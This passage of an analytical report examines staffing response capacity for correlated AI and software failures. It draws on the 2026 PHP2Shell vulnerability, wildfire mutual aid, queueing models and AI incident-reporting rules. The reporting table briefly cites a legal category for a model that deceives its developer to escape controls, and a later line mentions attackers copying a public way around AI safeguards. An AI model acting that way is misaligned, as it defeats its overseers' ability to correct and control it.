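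Other work continued in the meantime. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 vulnerabilities published between July 1 and mid-October and 106 reports closed as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The team still had a backlog. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a false one takes the team as long as confirming a real one.

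Both accounts include appeals for donations, so their writers have a reason to stress staff shortages. But the Foundation also blames its own decision-making, which makes its account more credible. More money alone might not have ended the 2024 deadlock, and the Foundation has since begun to let the security team decide by majority.

### The leak and the decision to go offline

The developers planned to give the fix to the largest web hosts in secret, then release it to everyone on October 22. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) and *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) describe how the plan failed in its last two days.

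| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Attackers began probing for the flaws, according to Amazon |
| October 20, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online |
| October 21, early | The software distributor Chainguard published the fix before the agreed time, according to the PHP Foundation |
| October 21 | PHP released the fix a day early, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline |
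| Two hours after the announcement | Cloudflare had seen hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks |
| October 22 | The attempts had reached millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed |

Greig reports that Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who broke the secrecy by accident had not known about any restrictions. The developers could not bring the release forward as soon as word got out because they were still packaging the fix.

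Every organisation that ran PHP now had to decide what to do within hours. Security agencies in several countries advised those that could not patch immediately to consider going offline. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the British government took sites offline to protect data, and that the BBC and local councils also acted. Japanese banks and airlines took services down. According to *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of press reports, the Wikimedia Foundation switched off several systems as a precaution, which briefly kept some readers from parts of Wikipedia.

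If a day offline costs an organisation £10,000 and a break-in would cost £2 million, going offline is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day exceeds 0.5%. On October 21 nobody could say whether the chance was above or below that. The PHP Foundation had seen no working attack among those circulating online, but one security researcher told CNBC that his team had built one in less than a day. Senior managers had to decide on this evidence whether to go offline, and they had to decide separately for each system they were responsible for.

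Don Smith of the security company Sophos told the BBC that the biggest challenge was finding and managing every place where PHP ran, since other companies' products may contain it without the user's knowledge (cited in Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線*). Alion sells emergency patching and so benefits from alarm, but the difficulty is plausible, and a hospital would have much the same trouble tracing a faulty base model through the products it uses.

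### Emergency or overreaction?

The feared wave of break-ins did not come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attacks had succeeded by October 26 against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable. By early December, some people were asking whether the response had been excessive. Irei (2026) phrases the question in *PHP2Shell postmortem* as "Real emergency or mass hysteria?"

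Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says the damage stayed small because the secrecy largely held, so big hosts had the fix in time, and because the flaws were hard to exploit. The Foundation complained about leaks, but the secret lasted ten weeks and failed only in the last two days, so Whittaker and the Foundation can both be right. Nobody can say how much each reason contributed, or how many break-ins the shutdowns prevented. We would expect a quiet week after either a successful response or a false alarm, so the outcome alone can't settle the argument.

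The work was far from finished. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal, cited by Greig, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) reported old versions that PHP's developers no longer repair. Cisco's security researchers suggested that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive the fix. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, PHP's developers had to repair seven more critical flaws in November, one of which remained from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, so administrators who had installed the October fix had to patch again.

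### When responders depend on what has failed

The Dutch national cybersecurity centre took its website offline because of the PHP flaws, according to Alion's summary of the BBC report. People normally use such a site to learn what to do about a flaw. The centre could still reach the press and other agencies, so this was probably only an inconvenience. CrowdStrike's customers had a worse version of this problem when the keys they needed to unlock crashed computers were stored on computers that had also crashed.

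Responders increasingly use AI too. PHP's security team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service restricted to approved defenders. Daubois says the service checks whether a reported attack works as described, groups reports that share a cause, and suggests which to read first. The team also had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. A person still makes every final judgement and writes or reviews every patch, but Daubois says handling the volume of reports by hand is no longer realistic.

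This is a documented case of responders relying on AI, but not of AI failing them when they needed it. If a base model fails, the security teams that use it may lose their tools on the same day that hospitals and banks lose theirs. The response itself could also cut off their tools, as when a US order led to the withdrawal of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Suppose a team receives 8 reports a day and can handle 10 with AI but only 4 without it. During a three-day AI outage, 12 reports pile up. When the AI returns, the team can clear only 2 of them a day, so the backlog lasts another six days. The delay would be longer if the outage also increased the number of reports, or if the staff had lost practice at working without AI. A wrong output could do more harm than an outage, because a tool that mistakes two different flaws for one may lead the team to close a report it should have acted on.

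### Wildfire and the strain on shared crews

Nobody has measured how often AI incidents overwhelm the people who handle them, because the incident databases record neither workloads nor staffing. Wildfire response is much better documented. American fire agencies share crews, aircraft and equipment through a national system and rate the strain on it from 1 to 5, so researchers can compare that strain with the demand for responders.

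In *Increasing synchronous fire danger in forests of the western United States*, Abatzoglou, Juang and colleagues (2021) compared widespread fire danger with strain on national firefighting resources. They counted a day as one of widespread danger when at least 40% of the forested land had fire weather among the worst 10% for that location. Years with more of these days also tended to have more days of high strain, with a correlation of 0.85. Widespread danger in western forests accounts for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation between years in the number of high-strain days. The rest could come from fires elsewhere, staffing, or how often dry forests caught fire. Because the correlation compares yearly totals, a dispatcher can't use it to predict how many crews will be missing on a given bad day.

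*Increasing synchronicity of global extreme fire weather* (Yin, Abatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of days with widespread extreme fire weather more than doubled in most regions between 1979 and 2024. It attributes over half of the increase to human-caused climate change. The number of large fires did not necessarily double, because fires also need fuel and a spark. But agencies have to keep crews on standby at home on such days whether or not a fire starts, and those crews can't help elsewhere. In July 2026 the United States reached national wildfire preparedness level 5, at which major fires in several regions may exhaust the country's firefighting resources.

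### Why mutual aid fails when everyone needs it

Fire agencies have long used *mutual aid*, in which organisations or countries lend each other responders. It works because a lender usually has crews to spare when a borrower is in trouble. For example, three regions might each have 100 crews and need 60 in an ordinary week and 150 in a bad one. If one region has a bad week, it is 50 crews short, and its two neighbours can lend it up to 40 each. If two regions have a bad week at once, they are 100 crews short between them, and the third can lend only 40.

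If each region has a bad week 10% of the time, the value of lending depends on how often those weeks coincide.

| When bad weeks happen | Region runs short without lending | Region runs short with lending |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each region | 10% of weeks | 1.9% of weeks |
| Half come from a drought that hits all three regions | 10% | 5.5% |
| Always in all three regions at once | 10% | 10% |

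The first figure in the last column is 10% × (1 − 0.9²), the chance that a region has a bad week and at least one neighbour does too. In the last row, all three regions have signed the agreement in good faith, but it provides no help. A record of successful loans would not reveal this problem in advance, because loans succeed when the lenders have no emergency of their own.

A fire agency can seek help from the other hemisphere, where it is winter, although longer fire seasons leave less time when either hemisphere is free to help. Yin and colleagues found that the temperate and boreal regions of the north tend to have extreme fire weather at the same time, so neighbours such as the United States and Canada are not ideally placed to help each other.

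Distance matters much less when choosing an organisation to borrow responders from during an AI incident. A better lender would have a different provider, cloud region and set of security tools. But its staff would not know the borrower's records or have permission to change them, and they might need days to prepare before they could correct a single discharge summary.

Commercial security firms can also run short of responders. A firm may promise the same twenty specialists to two hundred customers, which is reasonable if the customers rarely call on the same day. Shared review services can back up too. Many software projects rely on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to review their security notices and assign each vulnerability an identification number. Daubois writes that some reviews now take weeks because the queue has grown so long. PHP issues its own numbers, so its developers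 could publish the October fix without waiting in that queue.

### Where the wildfire comparison breaks down

Engineers can copy a software fix to many deployments with almost no extra work, whereas a fire crew can work in only one place at a time. A provider's engineers may therefore have less work when one update breaks fifty deployments than when five unrelated faults break five. Counting each failed deployment as a separate incident would greatly exaggerate the need for experts.

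The work at each site is much more like firefighting. Suppose experts need 2,000 hours to diagnose and repair a fault centrally, and each site then needs one hour of checking. With 50 sites, the total is 2,050 hours, nearly all of it expert work. With 100,000 sites, the total is 102,000 hours, and the experts' share falls to 2%.

Software responders can also help from another continent within minutes, whereas fire crews need transport, food and somewhere to sleep. But fire agencies know roughly when the dangerous season will come and can move crews in advance. A faulty model update can come at any time of year, and the first warning may be a customer's complaint.

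## How much response capacity to hold

AI incidents don't follow a seasonal pattern, so an organisation that depends on AI has to decide how many responders to pay all year round. These responders are its *standing capacity*, and the extra people it can call in once an incident has begun are its *surge capacity*. How much of each to hold depends on *concurrency*, the number of incidents open at the same time. Two organisations with the same average concurrency can need very different numbers of responders.

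### Load and the square-root rule

Suppose a response service receives 0.5 incidents a day, and each one occupies a team for 10 days. The *load* is the arrival rate multiplied by the duration:

0.5 × 10 = 5

On average, then, five teams are busy. Even with no extra incidents, the average would double to 10 teams if the responders lost their own AI tools and took 20 days to handle each incident.

Five teams would often be too few, because incidents don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive independently and a team is always free to start work, the number of busy teams follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the chance of exactly *k* busy teams is e⁻⁵ × 5^*k* ÷ *k*!. The variance of this distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 teams. This is the reasoning behind the square-root rule for staffing, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017),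 in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain for call centres, hospitals and data centres:

teams = load + *z* × √load

A manager who wants more safety picks a larger *z*. With *z* = 2, the rule gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10 teams. More than 10 incidents are then open about 1.4% of the time, or about five days a year.

The calculation is slightly optimistic. van Leeuwaarden and colleagues point out that when every team is busy, a queue forms and work takes longer to clear than it would with unlimited teams. Allowing for the queue raises the 1.4% in this example to about 1.8%, if durations follow the exponential distribution that queueing models usually assume.

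Under this rule, larger services need proportionally less spare capacity. A service with a load of 5 needs 90% more teams than the average number busy, but one with a load of 500 needs only 9% more. Sharing teams helps for the same reason. Five organisations with a load of 1 each would need four teams apiece, or twenty in all, to match the protection that ten shared teams could give them.

### The same incidents in batches

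Now suppose common shocks cause the same incidents to arrive twenty at a time, every 40 days on average. The average is still 0.5 incidents a day and the load is still 5, but each batch occupies twenty teams for 10 days, and the teams may then have nothing to do for weeks. The number of batches open at once has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10/40, or 0.25. No batch is open 77.9% of the time, exactly one is open 19.5% of the time, and two or more are open 2.6% of the time.

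| Teams | Time short of teams, independent arrivals | Time short of teams, batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 22% |
| 20 | practically never | 2.6% |
| 40 | practically never | 0.2% |

With five teams, the service runs short less often when incidents arrive in batches, but each time it is at least fifteen teams short. Doubling the teams to ten doesn't make shortages rarer. Twenty teams are idle about three-quarters of the time, and the service still runs short on about ten days a year.

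*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) shows mathematically that this is a general problem. Batches place a "dangerous and deceptive stress" on a service, because people may have to wait even when staff are idle most of the time. Spare capacity has to grow in direct proportion to batch size. If the batches in the example grew to forty incidents and came just as often, the service would need forty teams to give the protection that twenty gave before. The square-root rule, applied to the doubled load, would give 17 teams, up from 10.

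Daw and colleagues applied their results to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City. They found that the tracing agency benefited significantly from hiring more staff than national guidelines recommended, and that it might have done better by changing when cases reached its tracers. An AI provider might similarly spread the less urgent checks at its customers' sites over several days.

The 2019 version, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, dealt directly with an AI system, the driverless car. When a car meets a situation it can't handle, a computer simulates several ways the next moments could go and sends each to a different remote driver, so one car creates a whole batch of requests. By the study's calculations, this system would still need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. However, the calculations covered a batch from one car, and a faulty update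 could leave a thousand cars needing help in the same minute.

With few response teams, incidents wait more often than the table shows, because the table leaves out backlogs. Ten teams need two rounds of 10 days to finish a batch, and another batch may arrive in the meantime. With backlogs included, incidents are waiting about 36% of the time, up from 22%. With twenty teams, the figure rises from 2.6% to 3.7%.

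Sharing response teams no longer helps either. If each batch brings four incidents to each of five organisations, the organisations need twenty teams in total whether they share or not.

### When another team stops paying for itself

The right number of teams depends on what they cost and what a shortage costs. Let *c* be the cost of keeping one team for a day, and *p* the harm done when an incident goes without a team for a day. A service that already has *n* teams pays *c* every day for one more, but the extra team prevents harm only when more than *n* incidents are open. It is worth adding as long as

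*p* × P(more than *n* incidents open) > *c*

The service should therefore add teams until the chance of needing one more falls to *c*/*p*, the ratio of standing cost to shortage cost. Economists call this a *newsvendor* problem, after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many will sell.

At a ratio of 0.05, the harm from a day without a needed team is twenty times the cost of keeping a team on standby for a day. With independent arrivals, the chance of needing a ninth team is 6.8% and the chance of needing a tenth is 3.2%, so the rule gives nine teams. With batches, the chance of needing one more team stays at 22% until the service has twenty, then drops to 2.6%, so the rule gives twenty. The next table applies the rule to other ratios and shows the share of work that would go undone, assuming that work missed for lack of a team is never made up.

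| Standing cost ÷ shortage cost | Independent: teams | Independent: work undone | Batches: teams | Batches: work undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.2% | 40 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 1.1% | 20 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 2.4% | 20 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 10% | 0 | 100% |

The two cases in the last row give different results, even though the number of incidents is the same, because batching changes how busy each team is. At a ratio of 0.25, a team has to be busy at least a quarter of the time to justify its cost. If incidents arrive independently, the first team is busy 99% of the time. If they arrive in batches, each of the first twenty teams is busy only 22% of the time. Twenty teams would cost as much as leaving all the work undone, and some work would still go undone. A manager who follows the rule would therefore hold no standing capacity, and no team would respond to any batch.

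The recommendation of zero teams depends on all twenty incidents ending on the same day. *Non-Stationary Queues with Batch Arrivals* (Daw, Fralix and Pender, 2020) shows that the number of open incidents can be written as a sum of independent random quantities, which makes other cases easy to calculate. If durations are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 10 days, a few long incidents keep some teams busy after the rest have finished. The rule then recommends eight teams at a ratio of 0.25. Even so, 38% of the work goes undone, compared with 10% for independent arrivals.

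Incidents with a common cause probably tend to last about equally long, because an obscure fault delays every team working on it. Pang and Whitt (2012), in *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*, found that this dependence changes the variance of the number of busy servers but not the average. In the example, the standard deviation is 7.2 teams if durations within a batch are independent and 10 if they are identical.

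### Surge contracts, triage and public funding

Surge capacity suits incidents that come in batches because the service pays for most of that capacity only when using it. Suppose a surge team costs four times as much per day as a standing team. If incidents come in batches, each of the first twenty teams has work 22% of the time, so hiring them only when needed costs 88% as much as keeping standing teams. The service could also pay each surge team a retainer of up to about 11% of a standing team's cost and still save money. If incidents arrive independently, there is work for a team 99% of the time, so a surge team would cost nearly four times as much as a standing one.

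This saving exists only if the teams come when called, and in a large shared failure that is as doubtful as mutual aid. A customer could ask its security firm how many other customers rely on the same specialists and the same base model.

Surge teams also take time to arrive. If twenty teams each take two days, each batch loses 40 of its 200 team-days. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated a surge of deteriorating patients in intensive care, where extra nurses took two hours to arrive. Over one 24-hour period, a hospital that waited for a shortage before calling extra nurses was short by 35 nurse-hours, while one that acted on forecasts, with an allowance for their uncertainty, was short by 24. The simulation used invented demand, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. Faulty AI updates are also much harder to forecast than illness.

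Triage can justify a few standing teams when the basic rule recommends none. Suppose four incidents in every batch of twenty threaten patients or payments, and leaving one of these unattended does five times as much harm as leaving one of the others. The ratio is then 0.05 for those four and 0.25 for the other sixteen, so the rule recommends four standing teams. These teams would handle the urgent incidents while the rest wait for surge teams, provided someone can tell on the first day which four are urgent.

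The ratio also depends on whose losses count. A firm that counts only its own might have a ratio of 0.25 and sensibly hold no teams. If patients, customers and other firms bear another four times as much harm, the ratio for society is 0.05, and the right number of teams is twenty. That gap is the economic case for public funding, or for rules requiring firms to hold more capacity. The case is strongest where a failure mostly hurts people who have no contract with the firm, and weak where the firm already bears most of the loss.

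A public service could also pool groups that don't share the same faults. For example, four groups of organisations might each have their own base model and their own batches of twenty. Separately, each group would need twenty teams, or eighty in all, and would run short 2.6% of the time. If the groups' batches were independent, sixty shared teams would run short only 1.9% of the time. The benefit would disappear if all four models ran in the same data centre and failed together.

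### One diagnosis for many sites

The example has so far counted every incident as 10 days of separate work, which exaggerates the workload when one fault causes them all. Twenty unrelated incidents take 20 × 10 = 200 team-days. If one team can diagnose the shared fault in 10 days and each site then needs one day of work, the total is

10 + 20 × 1 = 30 team-days

With a batch every 40 days, the load falls from 5 to 0.75. At a cost ratio of 0.05, the recommended number of standing teams drops from twenty to two, and the second is barely worth holding. This assumes that site work can't start until the diagnosis is complete and that all the sites then need their teams on the same day. If the sites can wait a little, two teams would finish everything 20 days after the fault appeared, compared with 11 days for twenty teams.

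The saving is so large in this example because the work at each site is short. If the faulty systems have filed wrong records for weeks and each site needs eight days to correct them, the total is 170 team-days, nearly as many as for separate incidents. At nine and a half days per site, nothing is saved. A planner should therefore estimate the shared work and the work per site separately for each kind of failure. The work per site may be close to zero for an outage or a bad update that the provider can reverse, but it was nearly all of the work in repairs like those after CrowdStrike's update.

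Thirty team-days of response work may require one expert team at the provider and a person at each of twenty sites, because the provider's engineers usually can't do the site work.

### Attacks that trigger more attacks

A batch of incidents comes from a single trigger, but incidents can also cause further incidents. In a *self-exciting* process, or Hawkes process, each event makes another more likely for a while. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) presents an insurance model that includes both mechanisms, in which attacks and the publication of new software flaws each make further attacks more likely.

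They fitted the model to attacks recorded in the public database Hackmageddon and to flaws listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. On any day, the expected rate of attacks is

2.42 + (0.077 × e^(−1.87 × age), added up over all published flaws) + (0.67 × e^(−1.87 × age), added up over all past attacks)

with ages in days. The effect of each attack halves about every nine hours, and one attack directly causes 0.67/1.87 = 0.36 further attacks on average. From these values, the long-run rate works out at about 6.9 attacks a day. Of these, 2.4 are spontaneous, 2.0 follow from published flaws, and 2.5 follow from earlier attacks.

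Boumezoued and colleagues then imagined an insurer that can help five policyholders a day, or fifty over a ten-day crisis, a capacity they chose for illustration. It counts new cases per day, so if each case occupied a team for ten days, the insurer would need fifty teams. The insurer starts to react on day three, when the number of attacks first exceeds its capacity. It can reduce spontaneous attacks (for instance, through stronger passwords), patch systems faster after earlier attacks, or make later attacks less contagious.

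Reducing spontaneous attacks made the most difference. When the insurer halved both spontaneous attacks and the remaining effect of earlier attacks, the total stayed at or below 49, just within the insurer's capacity, in 99.5% of 10,000 simulations. In a second calculation, cutting spontaneous attacks by about a third was enough to keep the average daily number within capacity.

Two features of the model make this result less reassuring. The insurer's capacity of five a day is below the long-run average of 6.9, so it would eventually fall behind even if attacks never came in clusters. The model also assumes that published flaws stop causing attacks once the insurer reacts. By the fitted values, this assumption alone cuts the long-run rate from 6.9 to 3.8 a day. Real emergencies don't always allow such a pause. For example, further PHP flaws followed PHP2Shell.

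The model is more useful as a warning that an analyst who doesn't know about a shared flaw will mistake some common-cause failures for contagion. When the researchers included only flaws that appeared in the attack database, each attack seemed to cause 0.59 others. With the full list of flaws, the figure fell to 0.36. The mistake also affects staffing. *Functional central limit theorems for stationary Hawkes processes* (Gao and Zhu, 2016) shows that with heavy self-exciting traffic, the number of busy servers approximately follows a normal distribution. If incidents last much longer than the effect of each attack, self-excitation multiplies the standard deviation by 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the number of further attacks each one causes. For a load of 5 and a margin of two standard deviations, that gives about 12 teams for *b* = 0.36 and 16 for *b* = 0.59, though the approximation is rough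 for a load this small.

For AI, the model fits attackers who copy one another after a way around an AI system's safeguards becomes public. It fits a faulty update poorly, because every deployment receives it at about the same time, leaving little to prevent by day three.

### Staffing when the arrival rate is uncertain

All these calculations assume that the planner knows how often incidents arrive. In practice, planners estimate the rate from past records, and *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* (2015) recommends treating it as a random quantity because forecasts contain errors. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) notes that ignoring this uncertainty typically makes the square-root rule too optimistic.

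When batches are rare, their rate can be very uncertain. Suppose a service has seen two batches in 80 days, which matches the assumed rate of one every 40 days. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from one batch every 11 days to one every 330. At a cost ratio of 0.05, the first rate justifies sixty standing teams and the second justifies none.

When the rate itself varies, a larger service no longer gets the full benefit of its size. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, write the rule in a more general form, as the average number of arrivals plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If demand on a given day may be any multiple *G* of its usual level, with an average of 1, the variance is

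load + load² × variance of *G*

The first term comes from random arrivals and the second from not knowing the rate. If *G* has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the margin is two standard deviations, a service with a load of 5 needs about 12 teams, only two more than the square-root rule gives. A service with a load of 500 needs about 1,000 teams, compared with 545 under the square-root rule.

Real services seem to fall between these extremes. Hong and colleagues found that variation in calls to New York City's 311 information line, measured on 96 weekdays in 2017, grew roughly as the average number of calls to the power 0.6. In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong estimated a power of 0.77 for a New York hospital emergency department. If the load grew a hundredfold, the safety margin would have to grow 10-fold under the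 square-root rule, about 16-fold at the call centre and about 35-fold at the hospital. Nobody has published such an estimate for AI incidents. Shared models would presumably push the power towards 1, because one fault then multiplies the work of every customer at once.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) found in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* that the square-root rule does not hold when uncertainty about the rate outweighs ordinary random variation. In that case, a newsvendor calculation like the one above is surprisingly accurate, even though it leaves out queueing details.

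Uncertainty also makes surge capacity more valuable. Hu and colleagues studied a hospital that books most of its nurses weeks ahead and can call in more, at a higher price, a few hours before a shift. They recommend setting the base staffing level near average demand, adjusting it for uncertainty, and adding nurses once the forecast for the shift is clear. In simulations, this cut annual staffing costs by 10–16%, or $2–3 million. The advantage was greatest when uncertainty about the rate of demand was the main source of variation.

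*Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) describes a staffing program that saved a further 8–13% over an existing method in a case study of nurses. The program runs its simulations in advance and produces a table of how many extra staff to call for each forecast, so managers don't have to calculate anything on the day. The model assumes that managers know the true arrival rate just before each shift, but nobody knows that rate before an AI failure.

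Responders could still use a table of this kind shortly after an AI failure starts. Once the provider identifies the faulty version, it can count from its records how many customers used that version, and the table could give the number of surge teams needed for 50, 500 or 5,000 sites. Before a fault occurs, the customers would have to agree on the table and on who pays.

### When the tail is unknown

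Planners often describe the future as a few scenarios because they can't estimate a full distribution. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) shows that the best staffing level for a large system then matches the load in at most one scenario. Suppose the load has an 80% chance of being 50, an 18% chance of being 100, and a 2% chance of being 300. At a cost ratio of 0.05, the service should hold roughly 100 teams, because the chance of a higher load is 2%, which is below that ratio. Half the teams are then idle in the quiet scenario, and the service is 200 teams short in the worst one.

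The answer would be the same if the worst scenario had a load of 3,000. The cost rule depends on the likelihood of a shortage, not its size, as long as each missing team-day does the same harm. A planner can therefore calculate how often a rare disaster would have to happen to justify standing teams, without guessing how bad it would be. If a disaster occupied the teams for 10 days once a year, they would be busy 2.7% of the time, and each missing team-day would have to do 37 times as much harm as a team costs per day. If it happened once a decade, each would have to do 365 times as much.

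Few organisations could justify that for ordinary errors, though a hospital might for the few systems that can kill a patient. The assumption of equal harm also fails in a large shortage. A town can send patients elsewhere if one hospital loses its records system, but not if every hospital in the region does. The hundredth missing team then matters more than the first, which is a reason to hold more teams than the rule recommends.

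When insurers don't know how likely extreme losses are, they simulate many versions of a plausible disaster. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) adapts an epidemic model in which firms are susceptible, infected or no longer at risk, and lets the infection rates vary at random. Its main output is the probability that total losses exceed a given amount. The researchers fitted the model to attacks by the LockBit ransomware group between May and July 2024 and applied it to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. It predicted a 50% probability that the insurer would have to cover losses worth up to two days' revenue over a 100-day episode. The less likely, more expensive half of the results matters more for deciding how much response capacity to hold, but those estimates rest on a single episode that may not resemble the next one.

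A stress scenario can show a response service what it would have to change, even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is. Suppose a service with twenty teams considers a fault at 100 sites, each needing 10 days of work from one team. The total is 1,000 team-days, so the teams would need 50 days, and the last twenty sites would wait 40 days before anyone arrived.

One change is *planned degradation*, in which responders give everyone less than full service. In this example, a team could spend its first day at each site only on stopping further harm, for instance by switching off the assistant and returning staff to a manual procedure. Twenty teams would reach all 100 sites within five days. Full repairs would still take until about day 50, or a little longer if the teams lost time on return visits, but the faulty system would do far less damage in the meantime.

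Managers find it hard to make this switch during an emergency, because it means leaving the first sites half repaired. They could agree in advance on a trigger, such as having more than twice as many open incidents as teams, and decide which sites can manage without the AI and for how long. A site that can work by hand for a month doesn't need a team in the first week. But staff can lose the ability to work without the AI, so the service has to test these estimates regularly.

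## Who would respond to several AI crises at once

A response service can make some sites wait only if those sites accept its decisions. When a shared model fails, the affected sites belong to many organisations. Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that no single actor has authority over AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies, although a good response needs all of them.

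### Powers, information and staff

| Responder | What it can do | What it can see | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Roll back, restrict or withdraw the model | Errors across all customers, but little of the harm | Its engineers and safety researchers |
| Cloud operator | Repair, move or cut off computing power | Its own machines and tenants | Its operations staff |
| Deployer | Switch off its own application and work by hand | Harm to its own patients or customers | Its IT and front-line staff |
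| Sector regulator | Give orders to the firms it supervises | Reports from one sector | That sector's supervisors |
| US cyber agency (CISA) | Give orders to most civilian federal agencies and advise everyone else | Threats that companies choose to share | General security staff |
| US AI institute (CAISI) | Test models and advise | What developers share voluntarily | A small expert team |
| EU AI Office | Demand information and enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Incident reports from model providers | Officials, advised by a scientific panel |
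| Foreign counterparts | Act in their own countries and pass on warnings | Incidents at home | Their own cyber teams and AI institutes |

Few of these bodies publish how many people they could assign to an AI incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) puts the number of safety and security researchers at the leading developers in the hundreds, but most of them do research and are not on call. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the think tank CNAS by Egan, Michaels and Withers, CAISI had up to $10 million for 2024 and about the same for 2025.

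CISA has the clearest emergency powers of the American bodies. In 2024 it gave agencies two days to disconnect a flawed remote-access product. But its orders don't bind military and intelligence systems, independent agencies or most private companies. The orders must also address a threat to information security, so a provider's own faulty update might not qualify. A president who declares an emergency can draw on more than 130 other statutes, though the one used most often requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad. These powers are better suited to stopping a model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5, than to correcting records in a hospital.

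The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include accidental loss of performance. But its public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't assign the job to anyone. The memorandum also directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the agencies from a sudden withdrawal, but it could delay the rollback of a faulty update.

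The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission, which includes the office, has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

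### Reporting duties in December 2026

Three sets of rules matter most for a failure that reaches both Europe and the United States.

| Rule | Who reports | What has to be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
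| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance | Financial firms | Major incidents, judged by thresholds such as 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, more than 24 hours' duration, or a cost above €100,000 | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

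*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines for the AI Act and SB 53, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the DORA thresholds. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but does not apply until January 2027.

It is unclear how much Article 73 requires at present. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that it has applied since August 2, 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a change to the law has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers high-risk systems, and the rules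 that define those systems are among the ones postponed. A hospital's software supplier could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had their own reporting template since November 2025. The Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in 2026. Experts also disagree about which incidents the Act requires companies to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

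### Would separate reports reveal one cause?

Suppose the update that drops decimal points reaches a European bank, hospital and benefits office. If enough customers are affected, the bank has to notify its financial supervisor within a day. The hospital's supplier has to report the failure only if a patient suffers serious harm, and it may have up to 15 days to do so. The benefits office corrects a few payments and reports nothing.

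The reports that do exist go to different authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A report of a fault in OpenAI's own chatbot would therefore go to the AI Office, while a report of the same fault in a hospital product that another company built on OpenAI's model would normally go to a national authority.

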